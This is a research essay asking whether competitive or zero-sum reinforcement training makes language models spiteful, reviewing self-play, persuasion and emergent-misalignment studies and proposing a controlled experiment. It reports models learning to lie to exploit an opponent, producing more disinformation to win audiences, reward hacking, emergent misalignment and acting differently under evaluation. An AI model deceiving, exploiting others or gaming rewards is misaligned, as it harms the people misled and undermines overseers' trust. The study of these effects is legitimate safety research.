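Social Value Orientation is the most useful of the three because it can distinguish self-interest from a willingness to give up some of one's own gain to make another party lose. Jiao and colleagues describe the shift as individualistic, which suggests that the model moved towards ignoring the other party rather than harming it.

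The Prisoner's Dilemma gave the model a chance to learn spite, because whenever it earned extra by defecting, its partner lost. In the version that Piche and colleagues use, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting against a partner who cooperates therefore raises the model's own payoff by 2 and lowers the partner's by 3. An agent would cooperate in that round only if it gave the partner's payoff more than two thirds of the weight of its own (β below −2/3). The reward therefore discourages strong kindness but, like a zero-sum reward, favors neither self-interest nor spite over the other.

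If training split the credit evenly between "I gain" and "they lose", as in the earlier calculation, the model should become first individualistic and eventually competitive. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 1 on its own payoff and 0.6 on the other party's, which makes it prosocial. The table shows its angle when training only raises the weight on its own payoff, and when training also lowers the weight on the other party's payoff by the same amount.

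| Amount added | Only own gain gets credit | Own gain and the other's loss get equal credit |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 31° (prosocial) | 31° (prosocial) |
| **0.5** | 22° (individualistic) | 4° (individualistic) |
| **1.5** | 13° (individualistic) | −20° (competitive) |

Both accounts predict that a little training will make a model more individualistic. Only the self-interest account predicts that the model will never become spiteful with further training. A shift towards individualism is therefore some evidence for self-interest, but the evidence would be much stronger if the angle stayed above zero through a long training run.

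### When both sides learn

Piche and colleagues trained language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play in three games, rewarding each player for its own payoff. To keep the models from recognizing the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers removed its name and called the two actions A and B.

In their most elaborate game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide 10 coins in each round. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message, then says how many coins they want. If they are honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more, they earn a total of 100 points. If both demand everything, they get 5 coins each and earn a total of 55.

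All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded every coin. For each extra coin a player with the losing hand gets, it gains 1 point and its partner loses 10. Within a single round, a player that gave its partner's payoff even a tenth of the weight it gave its own would therefore have no reason to take the extra coins. Any concern for others that the models had picked up from human writing no longer had that much influence on their play.

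Greed hurt everyone here, including the greedy players. Self-interest explains the result, although the falling totals alone might suggest spite. Each player gains by demanding more in a given round, whatever the other demands, but neither wants the collapse that follows.

The training also taught deception where it was rewarded. When Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against GPT-5 nano, an OpenAI model that did not learn during the experiment, the Qwen model began to exploit it after about 150 training steps. It sometimes lied about who had the winning hand and then asked for a split that favored itself. This deception is an example of harm as a means, since every coin GPT-5 nano lost went to the Qwen model. Piche and colleagues did only one run because access to GPT-5 nano cost money.

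A natural remedy is to reward each player for the sum of both payoffs (β = −1). Models trained this way cooperated perfectly with each other, but greedy models took everything from them. Macé and colleagues raise a similar worry that reducing spite might make an AI system easier to exploit. They don't think this risk makes reducing spite a bad idea, partly because it arises only if other agents come to believe that the system is less spiteful.

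Piche and colleagues' own solution, Advantage Alignment, is more interesting for the question of spite than they may have intended. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the player's own *advantage*, meaning how much better the action turns out than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, which is roughly

c × (the player's own past advantages) × (the opponent's present advantage),

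where c is a positive constant and older advantages count for less. Suppose c times the player's past advantages comes to +0.5. An action that helps the opponent by 1 then gets an extra 0.5 of credit. If the game has gone badly and the figure is −0.5, an action that *hurts* the opponent by 1 gets the extra 0.5. The term therefore works like a spite weight that is negative after good treatment and positive after bad treatment.

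The resulting agents cooperated with cooperators and resisted greedy opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they learned tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In a game about dividing hats, books and balls, a single defection could lead them to defect from then on, much like the agents in Macé and colleagues' example that learn to punish a cheat forever. I would not call this vengefulness yet, since punishment that deters defection is in the punisher's own interest. But a method for teaching cooperation can directly reinforce harming an opponent, which matters to developers who want to avoid teaching vengeance.

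Piche and colleagues tested their agents in the games but not on unrelated tasks. In an earlier study that they cite, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), Liao, Tomlin and Klein trained language models in a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal, under rewards ranging from cooperative to competitive, to study how well the models negotiate. They varied only the reward, as a study of spite would need to do, so any later difference between the models must come from the reward or from chance. But they did not test how the differently trained models treat somebody after the negotiation is over.

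### Zero-sum games as reasoning practice

Developers already train language models on strictly zero-sum games, but they do it to improve reasoning. In the self-play experiment described in the first section, four models from the Qwen and Llama families played tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. Training on all three games produced the largest gains on reasoning benchmarks, and self-play did better than having the models imitate 25,000 games played by experts. Even a model that had already been trained to reason improved.

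One network plays both sides, which creates a problem if one side is easier to play. Suppose the player who moves first wins 60% of games and loses the rest. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the first player averages +0.2 and the second −0.2. The experimenters subtract the role's average from each result. A win then counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, so the network gets more credit for winning in the harder role.

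The experimenters also looked at the models' written reasoning and found that different games developed different patterns of thought, which carried over to other problems. Such transfer is a reason to ask whether spite carries over too. But the benchmarks have nobody to help or hurt, and the experimenters did not measure social behavior. *GameSmith* used many more games, but its benchmark averages don't measure social behavior either. The published scores therefore don't show whether either training procedure made its models kinder or crueler.

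Social games may be the more important case because, as noted earlier, a model has to represent what its opponent wants in order to bluff or bargain well. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains models on games of this type. Each player sees the conversation so far and some private information, says something in ordinary language, and at the end of the game receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. If training can reinforce a harm feature at all, it should do so in these games, because the winning move is often a sentence meant to mislead the other player.

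### Competing for customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience, and the models became more deceptive. Whether this shows that competition makes models malicious depends on who was harmed and how.

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions for every product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated people, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different life story, said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience had said about the two versions.

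Another model, GPT-4o, checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content. The figures are percentages of messages.

| Harmful content | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misrepresentation (sales)** | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| **Populism (elections)** | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
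| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| **Disinformation (elections)** | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| **Unsafe encouragement (social media)** | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| **Disinformation (social media)** | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten rows. In the last row, Llama's disinformation fell by 15% under one method and 29% under the other, even though its posts became more popular.

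Some of the increases are tiny in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, but the difference is about five pitches out of 1,024. Its pitches also hardly became more persuasive under that method, so there was little competitive success that deception could explain.

The pattern was also less consistent when El and Zou repeated everything with a different audience, simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Misrepresentation and populism rose for both models under both methods, but harm fell in seven of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm. Unsafe encouragement and social media disinformation each fell in three of four cases. El and Zou conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the type of harm.

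Training did make Llama's product descriptions more persuasive. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's description to the untrained model's 520 times, or 56%.

This harm fell on the customers and voters who believed something false, not on the rival. The model wrote its two versions separately, so neither could make the other worse. A salesman can likewise lie about a phone case to make a sale without having anything against the customer or the shop next door.

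The campaign statements do attack somebody, but not the model's competitor. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions described him as standing against "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The model had learned that voters like statements that attack an enemy. Because both competing statements promoted the same candidate, insulting the left could lower the other statement's chances only by making this one more popular.

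It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from competition. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained to raise a customer's rating of a single pitch. A model trained without a competitor to please the same audience might exaggerate just as much. On the question of spite, then, *Moloch's Bargain* mostly shows how a model can become more harmful without any motive to harm.

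### From narrow training to malice

The strongest evidence that narrow training can make a language model malicious comes from Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code, described earlier, which did not involve competition. In an extended version, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues report misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models, including claims that AI should enslave humans. They call this *emergent misalignment*.

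Keeping attacks within a game's rules may protect a model less than one would hope. In an experiment summarized in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, which attacks no one, led it to give misaligned answers 15.9% of the time. Competitive training might likewise lead a model to take on an unpleasant character even if all its moves are legal.

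However, these experiments trained models to imitate text, whereas self-play reinforces a model's own behavior. Results from reinforcement learning are more mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned through reinforcement to cheat on its tasks. It preferred cheating to honest attempts and sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar environments. But it didn't become broadly misaligned, and little carried over except a tendency to pursue success or reward when they were fairly easy to get.

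One would expect this if reinforcement learning mainly teaches strategies and reward-seeking, as the o3 study also suggests. A model that learned to win games might then look for a way to win whenever it recognized a contest, and otherwise leave people alone.

Other results, however, show that behavior learned through reinforcement can spread beyond the training task, as behavior learned through imitation can. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models into four games with built-in loopholes and found that the exploits they learned were not always narrow. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Anthropic has also found that reward hacking led to emergent misalignment and that inoculation prompting can prevent it.

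Reinforcement can change broad traits when the reward targets them. OpenAI reports that rewarding a model for beneficial traits improved it on dozens of evaluations of honesty, harmful advice and safety, even when the training covered a single domain. The trained model was also harder to push towards harmful behavior. A zero-sum reward is different because it depends on winning, whatever the model's attitude to the opponent. OpenAI's result would be a close analogy only if a developer rewarded a model for hostility itself.

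How far a bad trait spreads may depend on how similar the new situation is to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between test prompts and the harmful training data in the original model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. The paper also found no single direction of misalignment that carried over between the trained models, which counts against the idea that narrow training switches on one general evil character.

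If competitive training works the same way, hostility should be strongest in situations that the model represents much like its games, so it should be stronger in an auction than in a poetry lesson. A tester who asked the model only about enslaving humanity could easily miss that it had become hostile in price negotiations.

Debate adds a further complication because a debater sometimes has to defend an answer it believes is wrong. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports in its subtitle that training language models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment. If a debate-trained model turned out hostile, the cause might therefore be arguing against its beliefs rather than having an opponent. Finding out would require a comparison with a model that always defended its own view.

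### The study that asks the question directly

In December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it had investigated "whether RL training on constant-sum games generalizes to spitefulness" but had not yet published the work.

In the first of the project's two parts, the Center studied whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal such as spite during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contains more behavior consistent with that goal. The second part dealt with constant-sum games. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, describes the first part in its summary of a £74,344 grant for "Other-Regarding Goals". The Foresight Institute also funded the work.

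The grant's question bears on earlier models of how motives compete. In Geodesic's equations, a motive that starts out rare stays rare if another motive earns the same reward. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on stories full of spiteful characters and another on stories about people pursuing their own interests, then having both play the same constant-sum games. If the first copy ended up much more spiteful than the second, by more than the stories alone could explain, competition would be amplifying a motive that was already there. If the two copies ended up alike, the starting point would matter less than Geodesic's model implies.

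A year later, the results have still not appeared. The five publications in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) are about other subjects, and in early December 2026 the Center's research list included no study of constant-sum games. The Center has meanwhile narrowed its experimental work to malevolent characters in language models, so it is still interested in spite.

Staff changes could explain the delay. Mia Taylor, the researcher named on the grant, announced in *Summer Update 2025* that she was leaving at the end of August, and the Center's leadership changed twice in 2025. Null results often take longer to publish than striking ones, but an unfinished or ambiguous experiment would look the same from outside, so I take the delay as at most slight evidence that the experiment found no spite.

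### Selfishness or spite?

The published evidence on these models fits selfishness better than spite. The only measured change in social preferences outside the training game was towards individualism. The greedy models took coins because coins were worth points, and the deceptive ones told people what they wanted to hear. None of the results requires a positive β. This support is weaker than it seems, because models in the training games rarely had to give up anything to harm an opponent, and the only test of their willingness to do so was Jiao and colleagues' questionnaire on Social Value Orientation.

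The distinction matters because a developer can use incentives to change how a selfish model behaves. Piche and colleagues trained a new greedy learner against one of their Advantage Alignment agents, which responded to greedy play by playing greedily itself. The learner learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it more.

A sufficiently spiteful model would defect even if its opponent retaliates. In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a tit-for-tat player, always cooperating earns each side 30 points, while always defecting earns the defector 14 and the other player 9. A self-interested agent choosing between these two strategies would cooperate. If a spiteful agent instead values its own points minus β times its opponent's, cooperation is worth 30 − 30β and defection 14 − 9β. It therefore prefers to defect once β is above about 0.76, even though this loses it more than half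 its own points.

Training that makes a model selfish can be harmful even if the model never becomes spiteful. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, an agent's expected loss from fighting is 20(1 − β), which is 32 for a prosocial model with β = −0.6 and 20 for a self-interested one with β = 0. Training that only removes the prosocial model's kindness therefore reduces the expected loss from fighting by 12 units, the same amount as training that takes a self-interested model to β = 0.6.

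## An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could separate the five motives by training copies of one language model on the same games, changing only how each copy earns reward. The experimenter would then give the copies choices in settings without competition. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* counts something as a system's preference only if the system pursues it across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, and a drive to harm should have to meet the same standard.

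### The training arms

The training games should be a few dozen four-player text games in which every player can see all the scores. This makes a drive to harm opponents most likely to develop, so not finding one would be more informative. The scores must not add up to a constant. Otherwise, a player that raises its own score automatically improves its relative score, and the arms would hardly differ. Each game needs an action that lowers a player's own score by 1 point and a rival's by 5.

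Suppose A, B, C and D have 12, 10, 8 and 6 points near the end of a game, and B can use that action on A. B would fall to 9 points and A to 7, which would put B in first place.

| Training arm | B's reward | Change if B attacks A |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-sum** | Own score minus the others' average | +0.67 |
| **Rank-based** | +1, +⅓, −⅓ or −1 by place | +0.67 |
| **Absolute** | Own score | −1 |
| **Cooperative** | Average of all four scores | −1.5 |
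| **Single-agent** | Own score, with the other seats empty | No one to attack |

The absolute and cooperative arms discourage the attack, so if the zero-sum copies later do more harm than the absolute copies, the cause could be that absolute training made a model less harmful. Comparing the zero-sum and absolute copies with the single-agent arm and the untrained model should show which training changed the behavior.

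All arms should get the same amount of computing and the same rules. The rules should state what each action does to the scores but not what counts as a good result, because repeating "beat the others" thousands of times in training might by itself change how a copy behaves. Skill is harder to match, so every copy can take a common exam in which it plays for its own score against the same frozen opponents. The experimenter then compares the copies twice, once after equal computing and once at the points in training where their exam results were equal.

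The experiment should use a model that is cooperative before training, since that leaves more room to see an increase in harmful behavior. In *neuralFOMO*, Mistral Small 3.2 stayed cooperative throughout, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted losses to impose heavy penalties on a peer, even though the experimenters had given it no competitive training. The chosen model should also start out bad at the games, since one that already plays well has little left to learn.

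### Arms that test the remedies

The single-agent and absolute arms already test Macé and colleagues' proposal to replace zero-sum games, but three other remedies need separate arms.

*Selection on absolute performance.* Every arm should use population-based selection. The ordinary zero-sum arm selects the copies with the highest relative scores. The remedy arm keeps the zero-sum reward but selects copies by their own scores on the common exam, where they never meet and so can't gain by harming each other.

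A *gentle-winner bonus* gives each player a small extra reward for its rivals' scores, say 0.05 times their average. Adding it to the zero-sum reward has almost no effect, because it only lowers the weight on the rivals' average from 1 to 0.95, and B's attack still earns 0.58. In a game with a fixed total score, it would only rescale the reward. The bonus is more useful when added to the rank-based reward. If A is safely in first place, attacking B doesn't change A's place but lowers A's bonus by about 0.08. The remedy arm should therefore use the rank-based reward, and the bonus should reduce harm that doesn't improve the attacker's place more than harm that does.

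In inoculation prompting, a sentence in the training prompt tells the model to want its rivals to lose, and the experimenter removes that sentence before testing. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the sentence that most strongly brings out the unwanted trait in the model before it is trained.

Inoculation prompting is unusually hard to judge in zero-sum games. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns that a prompt that already describes the best policy suppresses all learning instead of one trait, because it leaves the model with nothing to learn. In a zero-sum game, "make the others lose" is such a prompt. The experimenter should check whether this prompt improves play before training starts, and whether the inoculated copies still learn the games.

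This remedy also needs a placebo arm that trains with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about honey. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that prompts that elicit the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. If the honey sentence works as well here, the benefit comes only from the conditionalization described earlier.

Newer versions of the technique may do better. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that using varied ordinary prompts instead of the inoculation prompt on clearly safe examples reduced leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data. In the experiment proposed here, the safe examples could be single-agent tasks. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a set of extra weights, trained in advance to show the unwanted trait, which developers attach during training and discard afterwards.

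I would run the five main arms first, because testing a remedy only makes sense if zero-sum training increases harm.

### The test choices

After training, each copy works as an agent on a company server and earns credits that it can spend on its own project. Each pair in the table lists the agent's credits first and the other party's second. In every case, the agent can also leave things as they are, at (10, 10). Unless the table says otherwise, the scene has no ranking, no sign of a grader and nothing that resembles the training games.

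| Choice | Result of acting | Harm drive | Rank-seeking | Self-interest | Reward-seeking | Game-bound strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free harm to another agent** | (10, 5) | Harms | No preference | No preference | Follows the expected grader | As before training |
| **Costly harm to another agent** | (9, 5) | Harms if β > 0.2 | Refuses | Refuses | Follows the expected grader | As before training |
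| **Costly harm in a game whose result is final** | (9, 5) | Harms if β > 0.2 | Refuses | Refuses | Follows the expected grader | May harm |
| **Costly harm to a bystander** | (9, 5) | Harms if β > 0.2 | Refuses | Refuses | Follows the expected grader | As before training |
| **Costly harm to a former opponent in a new setting** | (9, 5) | Harms if β > 0.2 | Refuses | Refuses | Follows the expected grader | As before training |
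| **Free help** | (10, 15) | Declines | No preference | No preference | Follows the expected grader | As before training |

The bystander could be a library whose archive is stored on the same server. The former opponent should be a rival that keeps the same name throughout training, with the name chosen at random for each run. If the system damaged only that rival's files, that would suggest a grudge.

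Several columns look alike, so the experimenter also has to change the costly-harm scene one feature at a time and see which change affects the copy's behavior.

| Change to the scene | Motive that should respond |
|---|---|
| The damage would destroy 10 credits instead of 5 | Harm drive |
| A leaderboard appears, and the damage would move the agent up a place | Rank-seeking |
| The damage would earn the agent 1 credit instead of costing 1 | Self-interest |
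| The agent has learned that graders reward or penalize damage | Reward-seeking |
| The layout and wording of the training games appear, but no one's place can change | Game-bound strategy |

The experimenter can teach the agent what graders want by training it on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. Stating this only in the prompt is not enough because, as they point out, models can be suspicious of claims in their context. One duplicate of each trained copy is trained on documents stating that graders reward damage to rival projects and users forbid it, and another on documents stating the reverse. A reward-seeker will behave differently in the two cases, while a copy with a strong harm drive should do damage in both.

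### Estimating β from a series of choices

A single choice shows only whether β is above or below some threshold. A series of choices at different prices gives an estimate. If the agent can pay c credits to destroy d of someone else's, its utility changes by βd − c. Models don't choose perfectly consistently, so the analysis should allow for noise. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, did this for language models that divided money, using a formula which for two options becomes

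P(harm) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βd − c)/λ)),

where a larger λ means noisier choices. An agent with β = 0.2 and λ = 2 would choose harm this often:

| Price (c) | Destroys 10 credits | Destroys 20 credits |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 73% | 88% |
| **2** | 50% | 73% |
| **4** | 27% | 50% |
| **6** | 12% | 27% |

The agent is indifferent at a price of 2 in the middle column and 4 in the last column, and both give β = 0.2. If it were instead indifferent at a price of 2 in both columns, it would be paying to press the button regardless of how much the button destroyed. An experimenter who tested only one amount of damage would mistake this for spite, so both columns are necessary.

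The test should also include some choices that affect no other party, to check that each copy prefers 10 credits to 9. If a copy doesn't, then giving up a credit to harm someone is no sacrifice for it, and β has no meaning.

Models often avoid inequality, which also complicates the experiment. Most of the models that Cook and colleagues studied offered close to an even split when they could have kept everything. An agent like that might destroy a richer party's credits to reduce inequality. Going from (10, 20) to (9, 15) narrows the gap from 10 to 6, while going from (10, 10) to (9, 5) opens a gap of 4. The experimenter should therefore estimate one β for richer parties and another for poorer ones, since a harm drive makes both positive.

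Some copies will never choose harm, however little they would have to give up. Cook and colleagues couldn't estimate the preferences of Gemma 3, which offered nothing every time. For such copies, the experimenter can report only an upper bound on β, and the free-help choices become more informative.

Relying on one questionnaire would be a mistake. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, inferred models' preferences from 15 standard instruments and from three games about shared resources. The instruments did not consistently predict play in the games, but a model of behavior fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. They also allowed for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and occasional random choices, any of which could otherwise look like a preference. A useful check is to estimate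 β from half of the scenes, such as those about files, and test whether that estimate predicts choices in the other half, such as those about budgets.

### Labels, beliefs and other ways to be fooled

The names of the options can matter more than the payoffs. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Taking away the game's name and rescaling the payoffs left cooperation between 89% and 100%. When the actions were renamed "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to 52%, 36% and 47%, even though the incentives were the same.

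Competitive training might change how a model reacts to the word "attack" without changing how much it values anyone's loss. In a test with options labeled "attack" and "decline", that change would look like a drive to harm. Half of the scenes should therefore use neutral labels that never appeared in training, assigned at random and listed in random order. The other half can use ordinary words. If zero-sum training raises harm only in the scenes with ordinary words, it has changed how the model responds to those words.

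A drawback of neutral labels is that models may play badly with them. The best model Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested came close to equilibrium play in only 42% of 48 random games with neutral labels. The choices that affect nobody else also help here, because a copy that fails them hasn't processed the payoffs correctly.

The role the prompt assigns can matter just as much. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% of the money when it advised the player, but gave away about 44% when a third-person prompt had it act as the player, so every arm should use the same mix of roles.

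**Scenes that resemble games.** The test scenes need to range from a quiet maintenance job, through an auction, to something that looks exactly like the training games. Scenes unlike the games are needed to show that a habit of harming opponents has spread, but a test with only those scenes could miss a habit that appears only in game-like settings. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar dependence on context when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt told it to format answers as Python strings.

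Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even when they meant the opposite. The experiment should therefore also test inoculated copies in scenes that include the sentence "You want everyone to do well", to check whether it makes them spiteful.

Anthropic notes that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a situation as an evaluation. Placing each choice within a long, ordinary task helps. Comparing arms helps more, because suspicion that is equally common in all arms can't produce a difference between them. But competitive training might itself make a model more suspicious, so the experimenter should count how often the models in each arm mention a test in their written reasoning.

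Developers may want an agent to punish cheating, and Macé and colleagues say that researchers still need good ways to tell such punishment from spite. Some experiments on people also make the two hard to separate. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could pay 1 token to remove 5 from somebody else, with no benefit to anyone. The price was the same as in the costly-harm scene, but the targets had relied on a language model for their work, and participants may have felt they were punishing cheating.

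In the main scenes, the other party should have done nothing wrong. Separate scenes can vary whether it has cheated and whether it will ever learn who damaged its work. If the model punishes cheats who will never learn who did it, that would point to vengefulness rather than deterrence. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes games in which a model can punish its own partner or act as a third party, and these games could be adapted for this.

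Untrained models can also punish in ways that look spiteful. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), several small models punished the players who had contributed most to a shared fund, even in the first round, when there was nothing to retaliate against. The pattern changed with model size and the wording of the penalty. Without the untrained model as a baseline, an experimenter might attribute this kind of punishment to competitive training.

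**Changed beliefs about others.** Zero-sum training might lead a copy to believe that everyone is hostile. *Social Priors* (2026) found that models trained on documents describing users as antisocial expected less in return from strangers in trust games and sent people less money. To rule out such caution as an explanation for the harm, the costly-harm scenes should make clear that the other party can't respond, as in the bakers' example. A trust game can measure the change in beliefs separately.

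### Looking for the other party's loss inside the network

The argument that rewarded harm becomes a motive depends on the network representing "the other party loses" in the same way in a game and on a server. An experimenter with access to the weights can test this, usually with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the network's internal activity. The experimenter trains the probe on game positions to predict how much a rival is about to lose, using examples in which that loss is unrelated to the agent's own gain or rank. If the probe also works on the server scenes, the two settings share a representation. If it fails there but a probe trained on server scenes succeeds, the network represents the two kinds of loss differently, and harm is more likely to stay in the game.

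A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. In Llama-3-8B, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could read the opponent's past behavior perfectly at every layer with a probe. But switching off the five attention heads that focused most on the opponent's moves shifted the model's chance of cooperating by only about 4 percentage points. Setting the activity along one direction to chosen values moved that chance from 0% to 92.5%.

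The next step is therefore *ablation*, which means removing the part of the model's activity that encodes the other party's loss and repeating the test choices. If zero-sum training has produced a harm drive, the trained model should accept a loss to harm the other party less often, at a rate closer to the untrained model's, while its choices that affect nobody else stay the same. The same ablation might make the untrained model do more harm when it loses nothing by it, because kindness depends on representing the other party's loss. Opposite effects in the two models would be good evidence that training had turned the other party's loss from a reason to hold back into a reason to act.

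Even then, ablation couldn't show that the system seeks a rival's loss for its own sake, because a system that seeks only rank also has to register that loss to know it has moved up. The bystander scenes are needed to distinguish the two.

Interfering with a network can also cause harm by accident. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that, without interference, Qwen 2.5 32B never chose to delete a user's photos when the alternative was to do nothing, but it did so 13% of the time when a random direction was added to its activity. Random directions also raised the rate at which it carried out harmful requests from 9% to 41%. The experimenter should therefore compare each ablation with the removal of many random directions of the same size. It is also worth repeating the search on fresh examples. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this, they found a different direction, and setting its value in the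 same way had almost no effect.

### How many training runs

The most important comparison is between the zero-sum and absolute arms, which share the same games and number of players and differ in the reward. Suppose absolute copies choose costly harm 10% of the time, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. The number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

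where δ is the difference to detect, here 0.10, and σ is the standard deviation of the results from run to run. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance.

Nobody has measured σ for this experiment, so it would have to be estimated from a pilot. If runs that differ only by chance vary by 8 percentage points, and each copy makes 400 choices, then σ is about 8.2 points. The formula then gives 10.5 runs per arm, and a correction for small samples raises that to 12, or 60 runs for the five main arms.

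The experiment would still need 12 runs per arm even if each copy made 4,000 choices. Treating every choice as independent would suggest that about 200 choices from one run of each arm were enough, but a difference between two runs could easily be due to chance. Dubiński and colleagues used between three and six runs for each of their mixtures of code and conversation. With three runs per arm, this experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more.

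### Results that would refute each side

If zero-sum copies did no more harm than absolute copies when harming an opponent lowered their own score, that would be strong evidence against the claim that competition creates a harm drive. Absolute training actively discourages the attack, so a harm drive should be easiest to see in this comparison.

To conclude that zero-sum training has little or no effect on spite, the experimenter would need to show that any difference between the arms is small, not just fail to detect one. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* used an equivalence test with a margin of 3 percentage points. Here, even a margin of 5 points would require nearly 50 runs per arm. The experimenter would also need to show that the test can detect spite. Taylor describes an experiment in which Maxime Riché trains a model to behave spitefully in simple scenarios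 based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and checks whether the spite spreads. A copy of the model trained directly, in many settings, to accept a loss in order to make others lose could serve as the check. If the test didn't detect spite in that copy, a null result for zero-sum training would be uninformative.

The opposite claim is that training teaches only strategies for use in games. This claim fails if zero-sum copies accept a loss to damage a bystander's work in scenes with no trace of a game, and do so more often than both the single-agent copies and the untrained model. If they also accept a larger loss when the damage is greater, and continue after learning that graders penalize it, then self-interest, rank-seeking and reward-seeking can't explain the result either.

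If single-agent copies become as harmful as zero-sum ones, the cause is something about reinforcement learning in general, and replacing zero-sum games with solitary tasks wouldn't help.
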